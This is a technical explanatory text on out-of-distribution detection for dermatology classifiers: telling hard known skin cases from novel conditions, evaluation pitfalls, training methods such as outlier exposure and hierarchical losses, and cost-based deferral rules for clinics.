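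Dermatologists can disagree about a case because of inherent uncertainty or annotation uncertainty. Inherent uncertainty means that the image and the patient's details don't settle the diagnosis. Annotation uncertainty comes from the labelling, for example from unclear instructions or an inexperienced reader. Only inherent uncertainty makes a case truly hard, but the votes alone don't show which kind caused the disagreement. In an informal review of the least certain cases, two other dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images. This supports using disagreement to label cases as hard, although the evidence comes from only two reviewers.

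Disagreement can even make it unclear whether a case is known. If the votes are split between acne, which is on the Google list, and rosacea, which is not, the photograph could go into either group. Stutz and colleagues combined the probabilities of individual conditions into low, medium and high risk. A developer could similarly combine them into "listed" and "unlisted", and report separately on the cases where neither is clearly more probable.

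A biopsy doesn't remove all doubt either. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which the mean kappa for agreement between observers examining the tissue was only about 0.5.

The main obstacle is a shortage of public data. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found no public study with several readers' diagnoses for each ISIC 2019 image, so it simulated nine dermatologists per image. The simulated disagreement depended only on the condition, so it cannot identify the hard images within a condition. Cino and colleagues have since released their data, but it covers only 270 images. SCIN has three opinions per case for part of the collection, but its public release merges them into one list that doesn't show who gave which.

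A practical way to identify hard cases is to use disagreement where a case has several diagnostic opinions and errors shared by several classifiers where it does not, and to report results for both. Rarity and image quality are better recorded as notes on each case, to help explain why the score flagged it.

### Why one AUROC hides the hard group

AUROC is the share of known–novel pairs that the score puts in the right order. With N known and M novel cases there are N × M such pairs, and the known case in each is either easy or hard. If N_e known cases are easy and N_h are hard, the number of correctly ordered pairs is

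N_e × M × AUROC_easy + N_h × M × AUROC_hard.

Dividing by N × M gives

pooled AUROC = (N_e / N) × AUROC_easy + (N_h / N) × AUROC_hard.

Suppose 75% of known cases are easy, with an AUROC of 0.90, and 25% are hard, with an AUROC of 0.60. The pooled AUROC is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.825, which looks respectable even though the score barely does better than guessing on the hard cases. A score with an AUROC of 0.825 in both groups would have the same pooled AUROC.

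The difference matters once a clinic sets a threshold. The table compares those two scores on 1,000 known and 250 novel cases, with each threshold set to catch 80% of the novel ones. It assumes that scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance.

| | Uneven score | Even score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, easy known cases | 0.90 | 0.825 |
| AUROC, hard known cases | 0.60 | 0.825 |
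| Pooled AUROC | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Easy known cases flagged | 124 of 750 | 237 of 750 |
| Hard known cases flagged | 171 of 250 | 79 of 250 |
| Novel cases flagged | 200 of 250 | 200 of 250 |

The uneven score raises slightly fewer false alarms, 295 against 316, but more than half of its false alarms are hard known cases. If a clinic used it to look for unlisted diseases, a flagged image would be nearly as likely to show a hard known case as a new condition.

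Someone with dermatological training should then look at the flagged images. If most of the hard cases among them are blurred, better photographs may help. If most show one condition, the training set may need more images of it. The reviewer should also look at the novel cases that the score missed, because the labels the classifier gave them show which listed conditions they resemble.

### Finding wrong answers of any kind

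Failure detection tests whether a score can distinguish a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones, for conditions both on and off the classifier's list.

The usual way to display the result is a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Take five cases, ordered from the lowest OOD score to the highest, on which the classifier is right, right, wrong, right and wrong. As the system goes from answering only the first case to answering all five, its risk is 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% and 40%. The average of these values, about 20%, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Putting both wrong answers last would give 13%, while a random order would average 40%.

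The AURC here would be at least 13% under any ordering, because the classifier still makes two errors. AURC therefore improves with a more accurate classifier as well as with a better score. It doesn't distinguish hard known cases from novel ones, so it cannot replace the AUROCs by group.

Medical researchers were already using a similar curve. Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, reviewed 22 studies from 2016 to 2021 and found that researchers often plotted accuracy against the share of images the system kept. One study of skin lesions also counted wrong answers given with certainty, which are the most dangerous errors because nothing prompts a doctor to check them.

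Jaeger and colleagues argued that many studies of OOD detection aimed to catch a classifier's failures but tested only whether a score could identify images from outside the training distribution. On such a test, a score does better if it accepts known images that the classifier got wrong. The researchers proposed AURC as the main measure and compared scores from several fields on six image collections, including photographs of wildlife and slides of tissue. They also tested corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses and new classes. No method beat the highest class probability across all the collections and types of change.

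In tests with new classes, a developer should keep misclassified known images as a separate group, because a skin clinic needs to compare them with new conditions. Some researchers recommend leaving these images out, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a score catches failures caused by new classes.

They also compared expected entropy, which is supposed to respond to ambiguity in the data, with mutual information, which is supposed to respond to a model's unfamiliarity with an image. As predicted, expected entropy generally did better on ordinary test images, but mutual information did not do better on new classes. A measure may therefore fail to separate hard cases from new ones even if it is supposed to.

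They also found a rounding problem that is easy to overlook. Computers usually store probabilities with limited precision, so very confident answers can all round to exactly 1 and lose their order. On CIFAR-10, greater precision raised the AUROC from 86% to 95% for telling a vision transformer's right answers from its wrong ones. A comparison without this extra precision underrates the highest class probability as a confidence score.

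Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, applied the same approach to four biomedical tasks with various changes in the images. None of the scores they compared could reliably prevent silent failures, meaning wrong answers that raise no warning. They concluded that researchers need to understand what causes failures in the data, and built a tool that groups images by their internal features so that people can inspect them. These groups can miss some causes of failure, because training tends to make networks ignore image quality and other details that don't affect the label. Blurred photographs, for example, might not stand out in the features.

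### Do OOD methods miss ordinary mistakes?

Some researchers claim that scores designed to detect outside images are worse at finding misclassified known ones. Jaeger and colleagues' results mostly support this. The table gives AURC as a percentage for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100. The rows can't be compared with one another because the share of wrong answers differs between them.

| Test images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
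|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Known classes, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Known classes, unfamiliar subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance did worst relative to the highest class probability on unfamiliar subclasses. These images look unusual for their class, but the classifier can still label them correctly, as it might a melanoma without pigment. Distance did better than the highest class probability on two of the three sets of new classes. On the third, which consisted of animal classes held out from the wildlife photographs, its AURC was worse, at 36.0% against 26.7%.

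A newer test gave similar results, though it used video clips of human actions. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well four scores separated right answers from wrong ones, with no new classes present. On the Kinetics-600 collection, the AUROC was 87.3% for the highest class probability, 81.3% for maximum logit and 80.1% for energy. The order was the same on two other collections, with smaller gaps. On the fourth, EPIC-Kitchens, all the scores were within half a point of one another.

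A likely reason is that mistakes on known images often come from ambiguity between two listed conditions, which lowers the highest class probability but can leave energy and the maximum logit almost unchanged.

Training on outside images can have a similar effect. In outlier exposure, developers train the classifier to assign equal probability to every known condition when it sees such images. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this doesn't help failure detection, because it narrows the range of confidence on known images and brings the scores for right and wrong answers closer together. The best Google system also learned from unlisted conditions, but with a different penalty, so a developer who copies it should test how well it detects both errors on known conditions and new conditions.

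The claim is a fair rule of thumb, but it has exceptions, and most of the evidence is not medical. A score that misses ordinary mistakes may also be poor at separating them from new conditions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried 20 scores on birds and aircraft, and all of them did poorly at this.

### What can spoil the test

Tuning a detector on the test's novel conditions inflates its score. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, all with a true AUROC of 0.70 and each with an independent random error of 0.03. On average, the best would score about 0.76. Settings tested on the same images have related errors, so the real effect is usually smaller, but choosing the best setting still biases its score upward. Guha Roy and colleagues avoid this by using different rare conditions for validation and testing. The rule that divides easy cases from hard ones should also be set without using the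 test results, since a developer could adjust it until the hard group's results look better.

Labeling errors among the known cases can raise or lower the hard group's AUROC. If an easy psoriasis case is mislabeled as eczema, a correct prediction of psoriasis counts as an error and the case goes into the hard group, where its low OOD score raises the AUROC. If a case of scabies, a new condition, is mislabeled as eczema, it may also go into the hard group. Its high score is correct but counts as a false alarm, which lowers the AUROC.

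Hidden novel cases alone are unlikely to explain a very poor result. If they resemble the other novel cases, their AUROC against those cases is 0.5. To lower a group's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.60, they would have to make up 75% of the group, because 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60.

Checking labels helps, as long as the reviewers don't remove the hard cases along with the errors. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) told its reviewers to mark a label as an error only if they thought it was wrong, not merely because the case was ambiguous. Reviewers should also check a sample of unflagged cases. If they correct only the flagged ones, they will remove false alarms but leave missed novel cases, and the detector will seem better than it is.

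Finally, small groups give unreliable AUROCs. With 250 novel cases and 25 hard known ones, an AUROC of 0.60 has a margin of error of about ±0.11 by a standard approximation, so it can't be distinguished from guessing. With 250 hard cases, the margin is about ±0.05. Even these margins are too narrow if the cases are not independent. Cino and colleagues found duplicates and repeated pictures of the same lesion in ISIC 2019, and 250 novel cases may come from only a few diseases. A developer can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole patients and whole novel conditions at random, rather than single images, and recalculating each group's AUROC for each draw.

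## Methods that try to separate hard from new

A classifier trained only on listed conditions has no need to learn what unlisted ones look like. One remedy is to also train it on labelled cases of conditions too rare to list, which a clinic's archive usually holds. There may be too few cases of each rare condition for the classifier to learn to identify it, but together they can teach it to recognise when an image shows none of the listed conditions.

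### Training on known rare conditions

The simplest way to use rare cases is outlier exposure, which trains the model to give each of the 26 listed conditions a probability of 1/26, or about 4%, on those cases. If this carried over perfectly to new conditions, the highest class probability would separate hard cases from new ones. It would stay at about 50% for an eczema that could equally be psoriasis, and drop to about 4% for a new condition such as rosacea. On the Google benchmark, outlier exposure raised AUROC only from 72.1% to 72.9%.

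A reject class is a 27th output that stands for all the rare conditions together, and its probability is the OOD score. The score can therefore stay low when the classifier is unsure between two listed conditions. If the classifier gives eczema and psoriasis 48% each and the reject class 4%, the highest class probability is low, but the OOD score is also low, so the image does not look new.

One output then has to cover 68 rare training conditions that may have little in common. Guha Roy and colleagues instead gave each of them its own output, for 94 in total. Their hierarchical outlier detection loss, the penalty behind the benchmark's best result, has two terms:

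−log p(correct condition) − λ log p(correct group).

The fine term covers all 94 conditions. The coarse term, weighted by λ, has only two groups, "listed" and "rare". The OOD score is the probability of the rare group, p(out), which is the sum of the 68 rare outputs.

Suppose that, for a training case of infected eczema, the network gives 20% to that condition, 50% to the other rare conditions and 30% to the listed ones. The fine term is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and the coarse term before weighting is −log 0.7, or 0.36. Only a higher probability for infected eczema reduces the fine term, but moving probability from the listed conditions to any of the 68 rare ones reduces the coarse term. The coarse term should help with a condition such as rosacea, which has no output of its own, because the 68 rare outputs could total 60% even if none exceeds 5%.

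The table gives the results for single models with the same encoder. The last column applies each accuracy to the 1,192 known test cases.

| Training method | AUROC | Accuracy on known cases | Known cases misdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed conditions only | 72.1% | 69.1% | 368 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 68.2% | 379 |
| One reject class | 75.6% | 72.8% | 324 |
| 68 rare outputs, no coarse term | 78.3% | 75.6% | 291 |
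| 68 rare outputs, λ = 0.1 | 79.4% | 74.0% | 310 |
| 68 rare outputs, λ = 0.5 | 75.1% | 62.6% | 446 |
| 68 rare outputs, λ = 1 | 71.3% | 50.5% | 590 |

Most of the gain comes from separating the rare conditions. The coarse term raises AUROC by about one point, roughly the variation between training runs, and lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, but it also lowers FPR95 from 72.9% to 65.9%. With λ = 1, the classifier gets half the known cases wrong and is no better at finding new conditions than one trained without rare cases. Guha Roy and colleagues suggest that a large λ reduces training to little more than distinguishing listed conditions from rare ones.

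Higher accuracy can also raise the AUROC in the table, even if the remaining hard cases become no easier to tell from new ones. Suppose that in the first row, the AUROC is 50% for misdiagnosed known cases and 82% for correctly diagnosed ones, which would give the reported pooled AUROC of 72.1%. If accuracy then rose to 75.6% and those two figures stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would be 74.2%. Fewer misdiagnoses could therefore account for about two of the six points gained by adding 68 rare outputs.

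The hierarchical loss does not always raise accuracy. Guha Roy and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other encoders. In each, the hierarchical loss beat the reject class by about two points of AUROC, but accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, from 74.3% to 69.0% and from 74.4% to 70.7%. They had kept the version of each model with the best AUROC on validation cases, and accuracy peaked at a different stage of training. A developer who selects models the same way may get one that detects new conditions better but makes more mistakes on listed ones.

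Adding more rare conditions to the training set raised AUROC, but the gains shrank as the number of conditions grew. AUROC was 77.4% with 34 rare conditions, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with all 68. Guha Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect further conditions to help. The number of cases grew along with the number of conditions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

All these comparisons pool easy and hard known cases, so they don't measure whether p(out) is better than the highest class probability on the hard ones. There is reason to expect p(out) to do better where two listed conditions look alike. But training on rare cases can cause false alarms, for instance on listed moles that resemble the atypical nevi among the 68 rare conditions.

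### Whether training outliers resemble later ones

Li and colleagues object that an added class works only if the outliers used in training resemble those that appear later. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an added "something else" class. The added class caught bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did not reliably catch hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

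The experiment is extreme, with two known classes and two kinds of outlier, but the same failure would be serious in a skin clinic, because the unlisted conditions that most need catching often look like listed ones. Rosacea resembles acne, much as a hamster resembles a porcupine, and a model whose reject class was trained on very different diseases might classify rosacea as acne.

Dermatology may nevertheless meet the condition better than most fields. Unlisted skin diseases all appear on skin, and many are variants or relatives of one another. Archives contain real examples, so developers need not guess what outliers will look like. The Google benchmark uses different rare conditions for training and testing, so the seven-point gain in AUROC there is good evidence that one set of rare diseases somewhat resembles another. However, the published results group novel conditions by risk, not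 by how closely they resemble a listed one, so the gain could be large for distinctive diseases and small for lookalikes.

Everyday photographs are a much poorer substitute. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) trained a classifier on ISIC 2019 by outlier exposure, using pictures from 100 ImageNet categories as the outliers. On held-out skin conditions, its AUROC was 44.8%, worse than guessing. Learning to tell everyday objects from skin lesions evidently did not help the classifier detect unfamiliar lesions.

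Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on images from a new camera. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most sets of new classes, but it was less accurate on known classes, and its accuracy on altered images of those classes fell by more than 10%. The penalty had lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of unfamiliar images, including some that it could have labelled correctly. Anyone who trains a skin classifier this way should therefore also check its accuracy at a clinic that supplied no training images.

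### Protecting rare known conditions

When a known condition has few training images, its features tend to lie close to the boundaries with other conditions. Anudeep and Sundaresan argue that the classifier then mistakes images of that condition for new conditions, and images of new conditions for that one. Their system, MARVEL, tries to move those boundaries.

It does this by adding a margin to the training penalty. Suppose nevi have 50 times as many training images as dermatofibromas. For an image of a dermatofibroma, the penalty is calculated as if the nevus logit were higher by τ × log 50, which is 3.9 when τ = 1 and 7.8 when τ = 2. The network must therefore raise the dermatofibroma logit further above the nevus logit before the penalty becomes small. For an image of a nevus, the margin has the opposite sign, so a smaller lead is enough.

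MARVEL has three classifiers that share one encoder. One favours common conditions (τ = 0), one favours neither common nor rare conditions (τ = 1), and one favours rare conditions (τ = 2). Each has an extra output for outliers. A fourth part of the network is trained only to distinguish known images from outliers, and the OOD score averages its output with the outlier probabilities from the three classifiers.

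Keeping the outlier decision partly separate from diagnosis is a sensible response to rare conditions, but the skin results give little evidence about whether it works. MARVEL had the highest AUROC on unseen conditions of the methods compared, though it stayed below 85% on all three medical datasets. Its training outliers were the same everyday photographs that had failed with outlier exposure. The paper reports diagnostic accuracy separately for common and rare known conditions but pools them in its OOD results. Without a separate AUROC for the rare known conditions, readers can't tell whether the margins reduced false alarms on those conditions.

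Two features of the test make the results still harder to use. Melanoma appears in the list of ISIC 2019 conditions as both known and novel. One of the two entries may be a mistake for squamous cell carcinoma, the only one of the dataset's eight conditions missing from both groups. If melanomas really were in both, no detector could tell the known ones from the novel ones. The test also counts artificially blurred and otherwise damaged images of known conditions as outliers. MARVEL's reported 13% average reduction in FPR95 on ISIC 2019 therefore partly reflects how well it flags poor photographs of known conditions.

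### Ambiguity and ignorance

Another approach uses the source of the classifier's uncertainty. Researchers often split uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from ambiguity in the data, and an epistemic part, which comes from limits in what the model has learned. More training images would reduce only the epistemic part. If hard known cases were ambiguous and new conditions were merely unfamiliar, this split would distinguish them.

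An ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, can estimate both. Each network's training starts from different random weights, so the networks may disagree where the data do not settle the answer. The split is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

The first term on the right measures ambiguity, and the second measures ignorance. The table applies the formula to two networks that choose between eczema and psoriasis.

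| Image | Probability of eczema, network 1 | Probability of eczema, network 2 | Total | Ambiguity | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema that could be psoriasis | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unlisted condition, networks disagree | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Unlisted condition, networks agree | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% for both the first and second images, so an ordinary confidence score can't separate them, but the disagreement between the two networks can. Disagreement fails on the third image because both networks learned the same list of conditions from the same photographs. If scabies has the features that both use to recognise eczema, both will misdiagnose it as eczema.

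Li and colleagues argue that measuring a model's uncertainty about its parameters more accurately would not solve the problem. This uncertainty shrinks towards zero as training images of known conditions accumulate, but patients still arrive with new conditions. If a clinic trained its model on a million more photographs of eczema and psoriasis, the model would have little uncertainty about its parameters, but the clinic would still see just as many patients with scabies, which the model was not trained to recognise.

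In one illustration, a classifier sorted images of airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a pretrained network. Only the uncertainty in its last layer's weights was represented, using a probability distribution. With more training images, the distribution narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting images from outside these three classes. Its detection performance approached that of a classifier whose last layer had fixed weights.

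The argument is strongest for a small model like that one. Large networks can fit the same training images in many different ways, so the members of an ensemble may still give different predictions for unfamiliar images even with plenty of data. A skin clinic is also more likely to have too few images than too many. But a model with only 80 training cases of a listed condition has learned little about that condition too, so the ignorance score would flag rare known cases along with new ones.

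The split is also less clear in tests than its definition suggests. The disagreement term is mutual information, which did no better on new classes in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison. Li and colleagues' test on ambiguous known images used ordinary uncertainty scores rather than ensemble disagreement.

Ensembles can still help because averaging cancels some of the errors of individual models. Guha Roy and colleagues averaged p(out) over five models and did not use the models' disagreement. For the hierarchical loss with λ = 0.1, this raised AUROC from 79.4% to 81.6% and accuracy from 74.0% to 75.6%. Choosing five models from a pool of 40 with different pretraining and penalties gave the final AUROC of 83.0%. The evaluation again pooled the known cases, and accuracy rose too, so part of the AUROC improvement may again come from having fewer hard cases.

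### Density, entropy and atypicality

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti et al., 2023) uses a single network to measure uncertainty about the label and distance from the training images separately. The entropy of the network's class probabilities measures ambiguity, and the density of training features around the image measures familiarity. An image of eczema that could be psoriasis should have high entropy and high density, since many training images of both conditions lie nearby. A new condition should have low density, whatever its entropy.

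The method needs an encoder that does not give different-looking images the same features, so Mukhoti and colleagues constrain the network during training to preserve differences between inputs. To test the method on hard known cases, they added ambiguous handwritten digits to a standard digit collection and used pictures of clothing as the out-of-distribution images. Density separated the ambiguous digits from the clothing, but entropy did not.

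Separating hard digits from clothing is the right kind of test, but an easy one, because clothing looks nothing like a digit, whereas rosacea looks much like acne. The hard digits were also ambiguous rather than unusual, so the test included nothing like a melanoma without pigment, which a density score could still flag as new.

In *Beyond Confidence* (2023), Yuksekgonul and colleagues study unusual known cases in terms of atypicality, meaning how rare an input or its class is. They found that predictions for atypical inputs and classes were less accurate and more overconfident, and they used atypicality to adjust the model's confidence. In a case study on skin lesions, this improved performance across groups with different skin tones without information about which group a patient belonged to.

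This work concerns mistakes on known conditions, so it does not test whether atypicality can detect new ones. It does suggest a more modest use for a density score, which is to indicate when the classifier's stated confidence deserves less trust. That confidence is less trustworthy for an unusual image, whether the condition is a rare form of a listed disease or something else.

### Large pretrained models

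A classifier may miss a new condition because its encoder never learned the relevant features. Encoders trained on huge and varied collections might already have them. One such encoder is DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of it on eight image collections, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and rocks. They held out about a third of the classes in each collection as novel.

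With an unchanged encoder and Mahalanobis distance as the score, the detector's performance depended almost entirely on the type of novelty. When it caught 95% of images from a different domain, such as house numbers shown to a tissue classifier, it also flagged only 1.1% of known images. When it caught 95% of images from unseen classes in the same collection, it also flagged 81.2% of known images. The AUROC was 99.6% for images from a different domain and 62.3% for unseen classes.

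None of the eight collections contains skin images, but the low figure is close to the 57% that Di Salvo and colleagues got on skin lesions with another general-purpose encoder. A pretrained encoder with a distance score therefore seems to be better at rejecting irrelevant pictures than at finding unlisted diseases, which it does poorly.

Li and colleagues tested a much larger DINOv2 model and found that a linear oracle could separate most novel images from known ones using its features. Yang and colleagues' explanation of the second result, that DINOv2's features carry no structure that separates classes, is therefore too strong, at least for the larger model. But Li and colleagues also found that larger models did not close the gap between the oracle and the best available score.

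Ordinary training on a narrow collection has the opposite drawback. If every training image is a tissue slide, training does not reward the network for keeping features that distinguish slides from other pictures. In six of the eight collections, the features varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. To preserve more of this variation, Yang and colleagues removed from DINOv2's features the directions that separate the known classes, then trained the network to predict what remained while it learned its usual task. DINOv2 is not needed after training.

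For a ResNet-50 with Mahalanobis distance, this reduced false alarms on known images from 25.6% to 13.9% with the detector set to catch 95% of images from other domains. For unseen classes, false alarms fell from 70.1% to 59.1%, and AUROC rose from 72.4% to 77.6%. Flagging 59% of patients with listed conditions would still be unworkable in most clinics, and Yang and colleagues call this part of the problem largely unsolved. Because they pooled the known images, their results don't show whether the remaining false alarms fall mainly on hard cases or are spread across all known images.

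*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more optimistic result on skin images, an AUROC of 100% with a pretrained ConvNeXt network, but this result needs caution. The method makes small random changes to an image's features in directions where known images vary little, and measures how far the features move. The experimental setup describes the data only as a dermatological collection with diverse disease categories. One version of the method is reported to have an AUROC of 99.77% and an FPR95 of 42.04%, which cannot both be right for the same images. An FPR95 of 42% means that at least 0.05 × 0.42, or 2.1%, of the total area lies above the ROC curve, so the AUROC can be at most 97.9%.

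Vision-language models use written descriptions as well as images. CLIP, the best known, learned to match pictures with their captions, so a classifier can compare the features of a photograph with those of the phrase "a photo of a melanoma". In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP to analyse an image at three scales: as a whole, in four patches and in 16 smaller ones. They combine the features of each patch with those of the larger area around it, because a small detail may be hard to interpret without its surroundings.

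Lai and colleagues make artificial outliers from the training images, so they do not need labelled rare cases. Earlier methods used patches of background, but these show healthy skin, which looks quite unlike a disease the classifier was not trained on. Lai and colleagues instead take small patches from the edge of a lesion, choosing those that leave the classifier unsure of the condition even though it is sure when given the larger patch around them. They use these small patches as the outliers for outlier exposure.

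The method was tested on two sets of skin images. Skin-40 has 40 known conditions and 158 novel ones. In ISIC-4, nevi, melanomas, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions are known, and the other four ISIC 2019 conditions are novel. The table gives the AUROC with different artificial outliers, with and without combining features across scales.

| Artificial outliers | Skin-40, scales separate | Skin-40, scales combined | ISIC-4, scales separate | ISIC-4, scales combined |
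|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 69.7% | 79.2% | 81.9% |
| Background patches | 65.8% | 71.4% | 82.0% | 84.3% |
| Lesion-edge patches | 69.7% | 73.3% | 82.4% | 85.8% |

Patches from the edge of a lesion worked better as training outliers than background patches in every comparison, which agrees with Li and colleagues' point that training outliers should resemble those the model meets later. Edge patches are still a rough substitute for a new disease. On Skin-40 with separate scales, training without outliers did slightly better than training with either kind.

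The captions seem to contribute little. Four other methods that used CLIP reached between 63.1% and 69.1% on Skin-40, while an ordinary vision transformer without text reached 70.7% using a score that combines features and logits. The full method of Lai and colleagues beat this transformer by 2.7 points on Skin-40 and 1.5 on ISIC-4, but it still accepted 74% of novel images on Skin-40 when set to accept 95% of known ones.

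The method's final OOD score is still the highest class probability after averaging over the three scales, so an eczema that could equally be psoriasis can still look novel. Lai and colleagues pool easy and hard known images in both skin tests. On Skin-40, their classifier correctly classifies 72.8% of known images. The misclassified images, more than a quarter of the known set, could be compared separately with the novel ones.

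## Setting a deferral rule when the score mixes hard and new

No method tested so far reliably distinguishes hard known cases from new conditions on skin images, so a clinic will usually have to base its deferral rule on a score that mixes the two. How much this matters depends on what the clinic does with a flagged case. If it only wants to prevent wrong answers, deferring a hard known case can be right. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that if the classifier would get a known case wrong, there is no need to separate it from novel ones.

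That argument doesn't cover hard cases that the classifier would have diagnosed correctly. Those patients wait unnecessarily, and if reviewers have little time, they may delay someone who needed review more. Confusing hard cases with new ones also does harm when the two need different follow-up, such as a sharper photograph for one and a biopsy for the other. And if a health service counts flags as evidence of a new disease, a month of blurred photographs could be mistaken for an outbreak.

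### A rule from the cost of each mistake

To compare systems by their likely effect in a clinic, Guha Roy and colleagues gave each outcome a cost.

| | System answers | System defers |
|---|---|---|
| Known condition | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Novel condition | 1 | 0 |

These costs imply a deferral rule. Let q be the chance that a patient's condition is novel, and a the chance that the classifier is right if the condition is known. Answering costs 1 if the condition is novel, and also if it is known and the classifier is wrong, so the expected cost of answering is

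q + (1 − q)(1 − a) = 1 − (1 − q)a.

Deferring costs 0.5 if the condition is known and nothing if it is novel, so its expected cost is 0.5(1 − q). Deferring is cheaper when 0.5(1 − q) is less than 1 − (1 − q)a, which rearranges to

(1 − q)(a + 0.5) < 1.

If the condition is certainly known (q = 0), the system should defer when a, the classifier's chance of being right about a known condition, is below 0.5. If there is a 20% chance that the condition is new (q = 0.2), the rule becomes 0.8(a + 0.5) < 1, so the system should defer when a is below 0.75. Once q exceeds one third, the system should defer even if a is 1.

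Under these costs, two cases with the same chance of a correct answer can need different decisions. Suppose one is certainly either eczema or psoriasis, and the classifier has a 60% chance of naming it correctly. The left side of the rule is 1.1, so the system should answer. The other has a 40% chance of being a new condition, but the classifier would certainly name it correctly if it were a known one. The chance of a correct answer is again 60%, but the left side is 0.9, so the system should defer.

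Instead of applying this rule, Guha Roy and colleagues deferred whenever the probability of the rare group, p(out), was above a threshold. They tried different thresholds, and the penalty was lowest when the system caught 92% of the novel cases.

### How far to trust the costs

Guha Roy and colleagues call their penalties "qualitative approximations", and a dermatologist checked them. The penalties are reasonable for comparing two systems, but a clinic should not copy them.

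All wrong answers carry the same penalty, so calling a melanoma a mole counts as no worse than mistaking one harmless rash for another. If the penalty for missing a melanoma is instead 10 and the penalty for deferring is still 0.5, the system should defer a known lesion whenever the chance of missing a melanoma is above 5%.

Deferring a known case carries a penalty of 0.5 and deferring a novel one carries none, although both take up a clinician's time. If every deferral carried a penalty of 0.5, the rule would be to defer whenever (1 − q)a, the overall chance of a correct answer, is below 0.5. The source of the doubt, whether a hard known case or a new condition, would then make no difference. A clinic should therefore decide whether the two warrant different penalties before it pays for a method that separates them.

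The best threshold also depends on the share of novel cases, which was 44% in the Google test set. The table applies the costs to 1,000 cases, using the best system's 76.3% accuracy on known conditions.

| Share of novel cases | Cost of answering every case | Cost of deferring every case |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 573 | 280 |
| 20% | 390 | 400 |
| 5% | 275 | 475 |

In the test set, deferring every case to a clinician gives about half the total loss of answering every case, which favours a low threshold. If known and novel scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 83.0% means that catching 92% of novel cases also flags about 52% of known ones. The threshold with the lowest loss would then defer about 70% of the test cases. If only 5% of cases were novel, deferring every case would be much worse than answering every case, and the best threshold would be higher.

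### From a score to a chance

The rule needs q, a probability, but most OOD scores are not probabilities. Even p(out) can't be used directly, because it reflects the mix of cases in the training data, where about 11% were rare conditions. If p(out) is accurate for that mix, a developer can adjust it to another by converting it to odds:

odds in the clinic = odds from the score × (novel-to-known ratio in the clinic / novel-to-known ratio in training).

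A score of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25. In a clinic where 20% of cases are novel, the ratio of novel to known cases is 0.25, about twice the training ratio of 0.125, so the odds rise to about 0.5. That makes q about 33%, roughly the level at which deferring is better under the Google costs, whatever the classifier's accuracy. In a clinic with 5% novel cases, the same score gives a q of about 10%.

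The adjustment assumes that the clinic's novel conditions resemble the rare ones in training, which may well be false. The developer should therefore check the adjustment on validation cases of other rare conditions. Among cases with an estimated q of about 20%, roughly one in five should be novel. The developer should check a, the chance of being right, in a similar way, because predictions with 90% confidence may be right only 75% of the time.

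### Expected error and novelty together

Selective classification with OOD detection is the task of deciding which cases to answer when some are hard and others are novel. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for it. The system should defer an image x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − a) + c_out × p(x | novel) / p(x | known) > c_in.

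The first term depends on the expected error if the condition is known. The second is a density ratio, which compares how common such an image is among novel cases with how common it is among known ones. The constant c_in is the penalty for deferring a known case, and c_out is the penalty for answering a novel one. Both constants also depend on the share of novel cases and any limit on how many cases the clinic can defer.

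If c_out is zero, only the expected error matters, and the rule defers whenever confidence is below a fixed threshold. If c_in and c_out add up to one, only the density ratio matters, and the rule is a pure detector of novel conditions. The rule from the Google costs lies between these extremes. By Bayes' rule, the density ratio multiplied by the ratio of novel to known cases equals q / (1 − q), the odds that the case is novel. The Google rule can therefore be written as

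(1 − a) + q / (1 − q) > 0.5.

The terms add up, so a case can qualify for deferral because it is hard, may be new, or is a little of both. The classifier confidence required to avoid deferral therefore rises with q, the chance that the case is new, from 50% when q is zero to 61% when q is 10% and 93% when q is 30%.

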